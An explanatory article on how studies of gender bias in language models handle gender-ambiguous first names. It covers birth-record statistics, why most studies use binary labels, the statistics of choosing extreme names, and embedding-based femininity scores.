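# Gender-ambiguous first names in language models, and what binary gender labels miss

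## What can a first name tell anyone about gender?

A gender-ambiguous first name is one that parents give to both girls and boys in substantial numbers, such as Charlie, Parker or Casey in the United States. These names have become a small research subject because of how researchers test language models for gender bias. Language models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. To test one, a researcher changes the first name in a text, runs both versions through the model and compares the outputs. The names usually come from two lists, one female and one male, but some recent studies place names on a scale of femininity instead. When a test uses a name from the middle of that scale, such as Charlie, it is unclear whose treatment the test measures, a problem that did not arise with the two lists.

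### Four things that go by the word "gender"

Sex recorded at birth is an entry in an official file. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which may differ from that entry. Perceived gender is what somebody else assumes from a cue such as a name, a voice or a photograph. A name's gender association describes everyone with that name as a group, not any individual.

A job applicant called Charlie could have been recorded as female at birth and be non-binary, meaning that Charlie's gender identity is not simply woman or man. A recruiter who has seen only the CV could still picture a man. Slightly more than half of American babies now named Charlie are girls, but nobody could work out the applicant's recorded sex, the applicant's gender identity or the recruiter's assumption from that statistic.

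Researchers do confuse people's gender identity with the gender others perceive. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how language researchers use personal names, points to a study of computational linguistics papers that used names to infer authors' identity when studying who publishes, and other people's perception of them when studying who gets cited. Identity and perception can differ, and they require different evidence. Researchers can learn people's identities only by asking them, but can learn how others perceive them by asking those who read the name.

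*Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière, 2025), a study of citations, describes a second confusion, between a name and the person who bears it. A database can establish that a name is mostly feminine. Software that then labels a particular author "female" applies a property of the name to a person, and calls the result gender although the two available labels refer to sex. Such labels are often wrong, and much more often for some groups than for others. To avoid this confusion, the study examines only names and makes no claims about individual authors.

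### Turning birth records into a number

The usual source for a name's association in the United States is the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that runs public pensions. It counts names from applications for Social Security cards, each of which gives a first name and a sex. From those counts anyone can compute a name's share female:

share female = 100 × girls with the name ÷ (girls + boys with the name)

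*Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a year in which five girls and 15 boys are named Harry, making the name 25 percent female in that year. The real counts below cover births from 2020 through 2025 and come from the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the period 2020*.

| Name | Girls | Boys | Share female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olivia | 95,853 | at most 11,154 | at least 89.6% |
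| Charlie | 13,321 | 12,649 | 51.3% |
| Parker | 14,334 | 22,420 | 39.0% |
| River | 9,808 | 19,236 | 33.8% |
| Liam | at most 8,801 | 124,842 | at most 6.6% |

The figures for Olivia and Liam are only bounds because the list stops at 200 names for each sex. Olivia is not among the boys' 200, so the number of boys given that name can't exceed the number named Alex, the 200th name. Olivia's true figure is surely much closer to 100. Quartz used 2016 births and gave Olivia 0.99 on a scale where 1 means only one sex received the name.

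The Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names* describes some quirks in the counts, though none of them matter for Olivia. The agency does not edit the records, so the sex attached to a name is sometimes wrong. It counts each spelling separately. It also counts girls and boys separately and, to protect privacy, leaves out any count below five, which can badly distort the female share for a rare name. If six boys and four girls get the same name in one year, the public file shows six boys and no girls, and the female share comes out as 0 instead of 40%.

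Where "ambiguous" begins is a choice. A reasonable band is a share female from 25 to 75 percent, and that is what the term means below unless a study sets its own cut-off. Avery shows how much can hang on the choice. In 2018 the SSA counted 8,053 girls and 2,098 boys with that name, according to *What's in a Name?* (2021), a paper on software that classifies names. That makes Avery 79 percent female and puts it outside the band. You and colleagues would call it neutral, because they require only 10 percent of each sex. (Their rules as printed also overlap: a name that is 87 percent female satisfies both the definition of neutral and the definition of female.)

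A name's reputation as gender-neutral is a poor guide to its actual gender split. Quartz lists Jordan and Riley among gender-neutral options, but in the SSA's 2020–2025 counts, Jordan is at most 29 percent female and Riley is at least 72 percent female, so both are near the edges of the band or beyond them.

### Most names, and most people, are near the ends

*What's in a Name?* found 98,400 distinct names in the SSA data from 1880 through 2018, of which 10,773, or 11 percent, went to both girls and boys. A name counts as shared even if it went to a few thousand girls and only a handful of boys. Far fewer names pass a stricter test. DataHub's *Unisex Names*, a table that the news site FiveThirtyEight compiled, has a little over 900 names for which each sex makes up at least a third of living bearers, counting only names with 100 bearers or more.

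*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) studies four small open models from 2024 using a sample of 470 names, which also cluster at the ends of the scale. Of those names, 221 are within two percentage points of either end, and only 52 fall between 25 and 75 percent. The real clustering is probably even stronger, because the fullest cells in the paper's breakdown by ethnicity all hold exactly 30 names, which looks like a cap on the number of names per cell.

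Counts of people can look quite different from these counts of names, because a few names have enormous numbers of bearers and most have hardly any. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) kept only the names with at least 1,000 American births between 1938 and 2017 and still covered more than 99 percent of the people. Gautam and colleagues cite a century of Israeli records in which fewer than 3 percent of the names accounted for 91 percent of the population. Boys also share a smaller stock of names than girls. According to the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, the 1,000 most popular boys' names covered 76 percent of boys born in 2025, while the 1,000 most popular girls' names covered 67 percent of girls. A researcher who gives every name on the list equal weight will therefore end up with more female names than male ones, even though the sexes are about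 equal in number in the United States.

More than 5 percent of American children born in 2021 received a name split at least 20–80 between the sexes, up from barely 1.5 percent in 1971, according to figures from the sociologist Philip Cohen reported in Semafor's *Americans are increasingly giving babies androgynous names* (2022). In England and Wales the figure for 2021 was about 3 percent. The 25-to-75 band is narrower than Cohen's, so the share of names inside it must be somewhat lower, at a few percent of recent American births and, given the trend, less than that among adults.

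At the other extreme, about 75 percent of American babies born in 2024 got a name that is 99 percent one sex, down from about 82 percent over the last 50 years, according to Cohen's figures in *The 2024 baby name statistics are available* (2025). Together, the two results leave roughly a fifth of babies with names that belong mostly to one sex, with a visible minority of bearers from the other. A study that sorts names into two lists labels these "female" or "male" without comment.

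In some data, names missing from the reference lists are a larger gap than ambiguous names. *The role of gender in scholarly authorship* (2012) matched 2.8 million authorships of academic papers against the SSA's annual top-1,000 lists and accepted a name as gendered if at least 95 percent of its bearers were of one sex. Only 2.4 percent of the authorships had a name that failed this test, while 24.3 percent had a name that was not on the American lists.

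### The same name in another year or another country

You et al. labelled names year by year, and some of the labels changed substantially. Victory was male in 1933, female in 2000 and neutral in 2016. Carmin was male in 1924, neutral in 1958 and female in 2021. These cases call for a little caution, because a few births, or a count that drops below five, can change the label of a rare name. Morley was female in 2013, neutral in 2015 and female again in 2017, but American ideas about the name probably didn't change twice in four years.

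The gender balance of common names also changes over time, and the numbers for these names are large enough to trust. Harper used to be more common for boys but was over 97 percent female by 2016, according to Quartz. Emerson was close to evenly split in 2023 and 61 percent female a year later.

For a long time sociologists took such cases as the rule. Stanley Lieberson studied about 80 years of births and found that only 1 to 2 percent of children had a name with at least a third of its bearers from each sex. Harvard Magazine's *The Half-life of Robin and Kim* explains that an ambiguous name usually settles as female or male. The bandwagon theory behind this is that parents of boys abandon a name once too many girls have it. *The stability of androgynous names* (2021) disputes this with American data from 1880 to 2016, which show that most androgynous names rise and fall in popularity among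 girls and boys together and stay in use longer than other names. Leslie and Ashley did switch, but the paper attributes many such switches to a broader fashion for girls' names that end in a long "e" sound. The later study has more extensive data, and Cohen's figures fit it better, because the fraction of children with ambiguous names has more than tripled since 1971, while the bandwagon theory implies it should have stayed low.

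Geography matters at least as much. Andrea and Nicola are boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. Germany regulates names closely, and Gautam and colleagues note that it allowed these two only after a court judgment. In the United States, Andrea is among the 200 most popular girls' names for 2020–2025. Many Chinese names lose any gender association when written in the Latin alphabet. The percentage of people with a given name who are female should therefore be reported with a country and a range of birth years. American registry data provide little evidence about the gender of an Andrea who applies for a job in Milan.

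### What a language model does with a name

Software splits text into tokens, which are chunks the size of a common word or part of one, and the model works on these rather than on letters. A frequent name may be a single token, while a rare one may take three or four.

The model then computes a vector, also called an embedding, for each token. A vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that the model uses in all its later calculations. Training tends to give similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways, so the vector for Olivia has something in common with those for other girls' names, although no programmer put it there. The vector also depends on the surrounding words, so Charlie has a different vector in a sentence about a nurse than in one about a comedian.

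At the end of the calculation the model has a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into output probabilities that add up to one. An and colleagues used these to read off a model's assumption about a name. They asked whether a person with a given name was male or female, took the scores for the two words and ignored all other possible answers:

P(female) = e^(score of "female") ÷ (e^(score of "female") + e^(score of "male"))

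P(female) is 0.5 if the two scores are equal and about 0.88 if "female" scores two points higher. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the measure can't represent an answer like "could be either." Even when its value matches share female, P(female) describes which of two words a program would favor rather than describing births.

### Changing the name and nothing else

The method of swapping names is older than language models. Real job applicants differ in many ways, so social scientists who wanted to know whether employers discriminate wrote fictitious résumés of matched quality, put different names on them at random, sent them to employers with job openings and counted the replies. Because the names were assigned at random, a consistent gap in replies had to come from the names. The best-known of these experiments, which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan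 published in 2004 as "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?", was about race. Others used the design to study gender. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière cite experiments in psychology and in the sciences in which evaluators rated the same application more favorably under a masculine name than under a feminine one.

The same experiment takes little effort with a language model, and a researcher can send exactly the same text with every name. An and colleagues took 270 short biographies for each of 28 occupations, with names and gendered pronouns removed, inserted each of their 470 names and asked the model for the person's occupation, for a total of 3,553,200 prompts per model. For one dietitian's biography, Llama-3.1-8B answered "personal trainer" when the name was Hunter (5 percent female) or Dakota (30 percent), and "dietitian" when it was Ivory (59 percent) or Bonnie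 (99 percent). This single biography was hand-picked, so it shows little beyond how the method works.

The design's weak point is that a name hints at ethnicity, age and social class as well as gender. In Germany, for instance, people associate the name Kevin with a lower class. A model's treatment of a name can also depend on how common the name is, how many tokens it takes and whether somebody famous has it. So if Bonnie and Hunter get different answers, gender is only one possible reason. Researchers can address this by using many names, so that the other differences have a chance to average out, and by checking that they do.

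The applicant in such a test is also fictitious, with no birth record and no gender identity. Only the name and whatever the employer or the model associates with it can affect the outcome, so on gender the test measures the response to a perceived gender. To conclude anything about how a system treats women, one must also assume that real women mostly have names that others read as female. That assumption is safe for people named Olivia but not for people named Charlie, so the test alone cannot show which group of people a result for Charlie describes.

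## Why do most studies of name bias use only two gender labels?

Most researchers avoid the problem with names like Charlie by leaving them out and comparing only a list of female names with a list of male names. Some of their reasons for this are much better than others.

### How common the practice is

Three surveys have counted how often researchers in natural language processing (NLP) treat gender as binary. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) covers about 150 papers that mention the word "gender." *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) covers 176 articles on gender bias. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers on AI bias from four major venues over ten years.

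| Survey | Papers counted | Treat gender as binary |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé, papers on social gender | 84 | 78 (93%) |
| Cao and Daumé, coreference papers only | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Devinney and colleagues, collected in 2020 | 126 | 118 (94%) |
| Devinney and colleagues, collected in 2021 | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| Ghosh and Wilson, papers on gender bias | 151 | 138 (91%) |

Of the 176 articles surveyed, 159 (90 percent) treated gender as binary. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) reports over 93 percent for all 176, but that percentage is for the first batch of 126. Cao and Daumé report that 5.6 percent of papers explicitly included non-binary identities, which is one paper out of 18. All 18 were about coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person.

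Even after these corrections, about nine papers in ten use only two genders. The 82 percent in the 2021 batch may be a real improvement, but with only 50 papers the figure could easily be off by ten points. The 2025 survey can't show whether practice has improved, because its ten-year window mixes old papers with new ones.

Researchers now acknowledge this limitation much more often. About a fifth of the articles in the 2020 batch acknowledged that gender is not binary but used binary methods anyway, and about a third did in the 2021 batch. Ghosh and Wilson found a similar acknowledgment in 114 (83 percent) of the 138 papers in their sample that treated gender as binary.

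These surveys cover gender bias research in general, and the practice looks even more uniform in studies that use names. Devinney and colleagues found 29 articles that used first names as a sign of gender, and all 29 treated gender as binary.

### Two examples from late 2026

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave small open models from 2024 sentences with a blank, such as one about somebody who had just celebrated a 45th birthday, and asked which of two names fit better. They took the names from the Social Security Administration's 500 most popular names for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half of the trials paired a female name with a male name from the same decade, and the other half paired two names of the same sex from different decades.

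Over 300,000 answers, the models leaned toward female names, and also toward older names, popular names and names associated with white people. Gender had the largest effect of the four, but the order of the names mattered far more. Depending on the model, the odds of picking the first name were between 2.5 to 1 and 22 to 1. Putting a male name in second place raised those odds by a factor of 1.28 to 2.20. (The abstract mentions six models, but the tables list five and are inconsistent about the versions of Llama and Gemma.) The paper describes no step for handling names popular for both sexes. Such a name would count as female in one trial and male in another, depending on which list it came from.

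The other example is about hiring. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one female and one male for each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve listed the same qualifications and experience. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions received average estimates 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher than the female versions in all ten combinations of model and role.

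The versions also differed in title, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, so the name alone doesn't explain that gap. A follow-up with 300 résumés varied the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where those last three had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

Keita and colleagues used only she/her and he/him pronouns, and they state that their study does not cover non-binary candidates. They also point out that a title shows gender even when the first name is ambiguous. The name "Mr. Charlie Walker" would therefore mostly test how a model treats a man.

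### Records and datasets with two categories

The most common explanation Ghosh and Wilson found is that labelled datasets contain only two genders. Official statistics have the same limit, as do the categories American employers use to report on their staff. For example, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses two genders because it compares a model's assumptions about occupations with US employment figures, which count only women and men.

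Some studies also use two labels because earlier work did. Devinney and colleagues quote one paper that assumes two genders to stay compatible with existing datasets, and another that says it follows the literature. New datasets built this way give later researchers the same reason to use two labels. Hafner and colleagues also observe that most work on "gender bias" compares women with men, while work on bias against transgender and non-binary people usually appears under a separate LGBTQ heading. This separation makes it easy for researchers who compare women with men to treat other gender groups as outside their topic.

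The lack of data on non-binary people only partly explains why studies sort first names into two groups. The Social Security Administration records each baby as female or male, so researchers cannot use its files to identify non-binary people. But the same files, which researchers use to compile their two lists, also give the share of female bearers for every name with enough bearers of each sex. For Charlie, that share is 51.3 percent. Labeling the name "female" discards the fact that nearly half of its bearers were recorded as male.

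### Measures that compare two groups

Studies usually measure bias by subtracting one group's result from another's. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, define the gender gap in hiring as the percentage of male applicants whom a model would call back minus the percentage of female applicants, so a positive number means that the model favors men. This formula can't include a third group, and neither can most similar measures. Among the 176 articles, Devinney and colleagues counted 72 uses of a measure that compares a system's performance for women and men, and only 17 uses of a performance measure that allows more than two genders.

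In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado argues that the problem goes beyond the number of groups. She mainly criticizes methods based on word vectors, which she thinks treat the relation between genders as symmetrical and zero-sum. The P(female) measure from the previous section is also zero-sum, because a model can assign more probability to "female" only by assigning less to "male."

Still, measures designed for two groups are fairly easy to extend to more. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) adds a third group of words, newer pronouns such as xe and ze, and compares the groups in pairs. Three groups require three comparisons, and k groups require k(k − 1)/2. Each added comparison raises the chance of a false positive, and each group needs enough data, but the calculation is simple. If researchers instead place names on a scale from masculine to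 feminine, they can replace the pairwise comparisons with a regression line, whose slope shows how much the outcome changes as names become more feminine.

### Clear signals and small numbers

Strongly gendered names make results easier to interpret, because few people would dispute which gender Olivia or Liam suggests. Gautam and colleagues criticize most uses of names, but they allow that some names may be a more valid cue when the subject is perception. With a name like Casey, even a finding of no difference is hard to interpret, because the model may treat perceived women and men alike or may never have assumed a gender.

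Ambiguous names are also hard to collect. Researchers usually want names that are common enough to appear often in a model's training data and clearly associated with one ethnic group, so that they don't confuse the effect of ethnicity with that of gender. An and colleagues wanted ambiguous names, but they report that their thresholds for frequency and ethnicity (90 percent of a name's bearers in one group) reduced the number of ambiguous names in their 470-name sample.

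Suppose a researcher starts with 2,000 names, 100 of them ambiguous, and the filters keep one name in four. That leaves 25 ambiguous names, or about six for each of four ethnic groups. With six names, an unusual one, such as a celebrity's, can change the group's average a lot.

Devinney and colleagues warn that filtering for clearly gendered names favors some populations over others, because not every culture has such names. The filter removes many Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet, for example. An and colleagues drew 24 names from their sample at random, in equal numbers for each sex and ethnic group, to find example sentences. The six Asian names were Quynh, Huong, Thuy, Dong, Huy and Khoa, and at least five are Vietnamese. Six names are too few to prove much, but a result for "Asian women" from a list like this could easily be a result for Vietnamese names.

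### The statistical case for extreme names

There is a good statistical argument for names at the two ends. Give every name a position x, from 0 if all its bearers are male to 1 if all are female, and suppose that the outcome (a callback rate, for instance) changes with x along a straight line:

outcome = a + b × x + noise

The slope b is the gap between an all-male name and an all-female name, which is what the researcher wants to know. If the noise has standard deviation σ and there are n names, the uncertainty in the estimate of b is

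variance of the estimate = σ² ÷ (n × variance of x)

So the more widely the names spread along the scale, the more precise the estimate. (Here n counts names and not prompts, because repeating a prompt with the same name does nothing to average out that name's other associations.)

If half of the names are at 0 and half are at 1, every name is 0.5 from the mean, and the variance of x is 0.5² = 0.25. If the names are spread evenly from 0 to 1, many are close to the mean, and the variance is only 1/12, a third as large. A study with an even spread therefore needs 300 names to match the precision of 100 names at the ends. A study that used only names between 25 and 75 percent female, evenly spread, would have a variance of 1/48 and would need 1,200 names.

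This applies beyond studies of names. Gelman (2008) describes it as well known that, when an effect is linear and the variance is constant, the best design puts half of the units at each extreme.

### Two points cannot reveal a curve

This argument depends on a linear relationship between how female a name is and how the model treats it, which a study can't check if it uses only names at the two ends. Suppose a model calls back 40 percent of applicants with all-male names and 44 percent of those with all-female names. If the relationship is linear, it would call back about 42 percent of applicants named Charlie. But that rate could be 44 percent if the model treats any hint of femininity as female, or 35 percent if it penalizes ambiguous names. A test using only the two lists would find the same four-point gap in all three cases. This is why Gelman adds that intermediate measurements may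 be useful if the relationship is not linear.

Testing the middle also requires far fewer names than the factor of three suggests, because the names don't have to be spread evenly. Suppose a study has 50 all-male names and 50 all-female names, and adds 25 names that are split half and half. The variance of x drops from 0.25 to 0.2 while the number of names rises from 100 to 125, so n × variance of x stays at 25 and the estimate of the slope is as precise as before. The extra names allow a comparison between the middle and the average of the two ends, with a standard error of 0.22σ, compared with 0.20σ for the gap between the ends.

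A curve can still be hard to detect. Unless ambiguous names do better or worse than both male and female names, their distance from the straight line is at most half of the gap between the two, so the effect is smaller and is measured slightly less precisely. In the example, a model that treats Charlie as fully female departs from the line by two points, while the gap is four. A model that gives Charlie 35 percent departs from the line by seven points, which would be much easier to detect.

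Using only extreme names can also make gender look more important than it is. Preacher (2015) explains that selecting extremes does not bias the slope but usually inflates standardized effect sizes, such as the share of variation a factor explains. Suppose the difference between the two ends, b, equals σ, the standard deviation of the variation that gender doesn't explain. Gender then explains 20 percent of the variation among names at the two ends but less than 8 percent among evenly spread names, although its effect is identical. Real names cluster near the ends, so the inflation would be milder in practice.

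### What two labels can answer

The best argument for using two labels is that they are enough to show whether hiring software discriminates between people whose names sound female and people whose names sound male. Gao and colleagues gave each of 13 models 48,048 pairs of matched applications and asked whether to call the applicant. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favored men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve later models, ten favored women, by as much as 5.80 points, and two had no measurable gap, including GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026. Two labels were enough to show that the direction of the bias had reversed in most later models, without rating how feminine each name sounded.

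Devinney and colleagues also acknowledge that names have advantages for studying groups. Researchers can choose names that signal both gender and ethnicity, and a test that compares groups is less likely to misgender someone (refer to them as the wrong gender).

This defense covers names near the ends of the scale, which are common, since about three quarters of recent American babies have a name that is 99 percent one sex. Even for these names, a phrase like "the model favors women" needs care. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men in every model they tested, while most of the models in the callback study favored women. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks, cues and sets of models, but neither shows how language models treat women in general.

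The difference in how a model treats Olivia and Liam helps predict how it treats Charlie only if the model's response changes roughly linearly with how feminine a name is. Even then, the difference doesn't show how the model treats an applicant who writes "they/them" on a résumé, because neither the female nor the male list includes anyone who does that.

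## How is a name's femininity measured inside a language model?

Researchers need to place each name on a scale to check whether a model's response changes in a straight line from Liam through Charlie to Olivia. The share of a name's bearers who are female provides one scale, but it reflects how American parents named their children, and a model may have learned different associations from its training text. An and colleagues therefore built a second scale from the model's own vectors. They computed a gender direction, a line in the model's vector space along which feminine and masculine words separate, and used each name's position along it as the name's femininity score.

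### From word pairs to a direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced the method in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They used vectors learned from Google News articles, with one fixed vector of 300 numbers for each word. Differences between these vectors capture some relationships between words. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". When they placed occupations along the difference between "she" and "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were nearest the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege nearest the "he" end.

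A scale based on a single pair of words is unreliable, though. "Man" can also mean people in general, and it is a verb in "man the station." These other uses affect its vector, so "woman" minus "man" points in a slightly different direction from "she" minus "he." Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points is most spread out.

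An and colleagues adapted this to models in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. They dropped the pair "Mary" and "John", so that no first name would help define the scale, and kept the other nine: she/he, her/his, woman/man, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. They then found the direction in four steps:

1. Take 3,000 sentences from English Wikipedia for each word, and copy each sentence with the word swapped for its partner. Both words in a pair now appear in the same 6,000 sentences.
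2. Run the sentences through the model and average each word's vectors. (If the model splits a word into several tokens, average those first.)
3. Find the midpoint of each pair and subtract it from both words. This removes what the two have in common, such as parenthood in the case of "mother" and "father".
4. Apply PCA to the 18 vectors that result, and keep only the direction of greatest spread.

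In symbols, let f and m be the averaged vectors of the feminine and the masculine word in a pair. Their midpoint is

c = (f + m) ÷ 2

and subtracting it leaves (f − m) ÷ 2 for the feminine word and the same arrow reversed for the masculine one. PCA then looks for the vector g, of length one, that makes this total as large as possible:

sum over the nine pairs of [(f − m) · g]²

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adds up the results. PCA doesn't determine which end of the line is feminine, so An and colleagues set the direction of each model's line to make the feminine end positive.

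To place names on the line, they put each of their 470 names into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences, ten for each of the 24 names they had drawn for this purpose. Averaging a name's vectors over those sentences gives a single vector n, and

femininity score = n · g

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that a model's vectors had only two numbers and that there were only two word pairs. The vectors here are invented.

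| Word or name | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| she | (7, 12) | 12.8 |
| he | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| mother | (14, 5) | 14.2 |
| father | (3, 3) | 4.2 |
| Olivia | (9, 10) | 13.2 |
| Charlie | (7, 4) | 8.0 |
| Liam | (3, 1) | 3.0 |

"She" minus "he" is (5, 10) and "mother" minus "father" is (11, 2), so the two pairs point in rather different directions. PCA gives g = (0.8, 0.6), which lies between them. Along g, the members of each pair are 10 apart (5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6 for the pronouns and 11 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 for the parents). They also differ by 5 at right angles to g, but in opposite directions for the two pairs. The explained variance, which is the share of the spread that g captures, is 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 80 percent.

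Charlie's score is 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8.0, about halfway between Liam and Olivia. A name with the vector (4, 8) would also score 8.0, although its vector is quite far from Charlie's, because the score measures only position along the line.

### How well the direction works

PCA on nine pairs produces nine components, so each would explain 11 percent of the variance if it were spread evenly. The first component explained 39.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, 31.6 percent in Mistral-7B, 39.2 percent in OLMo-7B and 41.9 percent in Phi-3.5-mini. When An and colleagues ran the same analysis in Llama on ten pairs of unrelated words, such as "sun" and "elephant", the first component explained 17.7 percent. Feminine and masculine words therefore share a direction, but it explains less than half of the variance in every model.

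Explained variance doesn't measure anything about names, so An and colleagues also ran a direct test. They labeled each name "female" if its share female was above 50 percent and "male" if it was below. They trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) on 70 percent of the names, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with five random splits. One version used each name's full vector, and another used only its femininity score.

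| Model | Full vector | Score only | Position on a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 55.6% |

In Llama, the score alone does as well as the full vector, and in OLMo and Phi it does better. The score is computed from the vector, so it can't contain more information, and the full-vector classifier probably does worse because of overfitting. With thousands of numbers per name and only 329 names to learn from, it picks up coincidences that don't hold for other names. The full-vector column therefore probably underestimates the gender information in the vectors, and a score that matches it may still miss some of that information.

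The accuracy isn't especially high either. Since 255 of the 470 names are more than 50 percent female, labeling every name female would be right 54 percent of the time. If Llama's error rate of about 25 percent holds for the whole sample, the score misclassifies about 117 names. Only 52 names are ambiguous, so at least 65 of the errors must involve names that belong mostly to one sex, or about one in six of those names.

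Mistral is the weakest case. Its second component explains 21.7 percent of the variance, more than in any of the other three models, so gender may be spread over two directions. When An and colleagues averaged the first two components, accuracy fell to 51.8 percent. Giving the classifier both positions separately would have been a fairer test of two dimensions, because the sign of a component is arbitrary and averaging two of them can cancel out much of the useful information. An and colleagues kept the first component for all four models.

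### Comparing the score with birth records and with the model's answers

An and colleagues then compared three numbers for each name: its femininity score, its share female (on an adjusted scale) and P(female), the probability the model gives to "female" rather than "male" when asked which the person is. The table shows the correlations between these numbers, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

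| Model | Score and share female | P(female) and share female | Score and P(female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The paper calls all of these correlations strong, which is fair for P(female) but generous for the score. Squaring a correlation gives the fraction of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 60 to 82 percent for P(female) and 16 to 46 percent for the score.

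Mistral's answers match the birth records best of the four, but its scores match them worst. The information about names must therefore be somewhere in its calculations, and the gender direction misses most of it. Part of the reason may be that the score comes from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, in which a person's gender may hardly matter, while P(female) comes from a question about gender. A low correlation for the score therefore reflects the measuring method and doesn't show that Mistral has no gender association for the names.

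### Does the scale show a continuum?

These correlations don't prove that models place names along a continuum, with Charlie somewhere between Liam and Olivia.

One problem is that the adjusted scale compresses the differences between ambiguous names. An and colleagues sorted names into ten groups by the share of people with each name who are female, with boundaries at 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 98 percent, and then stretched the groups to equal widths. A name that went from 1 percent female to 3.5 percent would move as far on the new scale as one that went from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. The ambiguous band, from 25 to 75 percent, shrinks from half of the original scale to a fifth of the new one.

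They did this to even out the distribution, because so many names fall near the ends of the scale. The stretched scale also has a mathematical advantage that the paper doesn't mention. Its boundaries are close to evenly spaced in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of girls to boys), and the gap between the model's scores for "female" and "male" is also a log-odds, so a straight line is more plausible on this scale than on the original one. But a correlation on the stretched scale depends heavily on the difference between names that are 1 percent female and names that are 8 percent female, and only a little on differences among names in the middle.

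A more serious problem is that a model with no gradations would produce the same sort of result. If a model gave one score to every name above 50 percent female and another to every name below it, the correlation between its scores and the stretched share female in this sample would be about 0.92, as high as any in the table. Enough random error would lower it to 0.65 or 0.40. The classifier test can't rule this out either, because it gave a name that is 51 percent female the same label as Olivia.

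A close look at the ambiguous names would help, but the sample has few of them. An and colleagues have 16 White, 18 Black and 18 Asian names that are between 25 and 75 percent female, and no Hispanic ones. Of the 67 Hispanic names, 60 are within two percentage points of 0 or 100 percent and only two are between 5 and 95 percent, so the sample can't show whether there is a continuum for Hispanic names. Asian names make up 35 percent of the ambiguous group but 19 percent of the full sample, so if ambiguous names had unusual scores, it would be hard to tell whether gender or ethnicity was responsible.

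Even a larger sample would show that ambiguous names fall in the middle only if their individual scores clustered there. Their average would also be in the middle if half of them scored like Olivia and half like Liam.

### Zero is not neutral

A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral, even though positive scores are feminine and negative ones are masculine. In the invented example, even "he" scores 2.8. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same problem in real vectors, where the words "male" and "female" were both on the feminine side of zero, with "female" further out. They speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" might be responsible.

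Judging by the axes of An and colleagues' plots, nearly all of Llama's scores lie between −0.15 and 0, and nearly all of Mistral's between −0.20 and 0. Almost every name is therefore on the "masculine" side in these two models, including names that only girls receive. OLMo's scores, by contrast, range from about −0.10 to 0.10.

This happens because step 3 centers the word pairs, but no step centers the names. A score of zero only means that a name's vector is at right angles to the gender direction. The scores also have no fixed unit. Llama's scores are within about 0.15 of zero in the Wikipedia sentences, but the axis for the same model runs from −5 to 10 when the names appear in biographies. A name's score also shifts when the sentence mentions the person's occupation. The score can therefore rank names within one model and one set of sentences, but "halfway between feminine and masculine"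 needs a separate definition.

### Measuring from neutral text instead

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, supplied such a definition. They gave eight open models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence indicated. For each sentence they computed

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

which runs from −1 to 1. They treated a sentence as neutral if s was within 0.05 of zero, and averaged the vectors of the neutral sentences to get a reference point. Then they subtracted this point from the vectors of the other sentences, averaged the feminine and the masculine ones separately (giving more weight to sentences with a larger s), scaled both averages to length one and took the difference. Positions on the resulting line start from text that the model itself treats as neutral.

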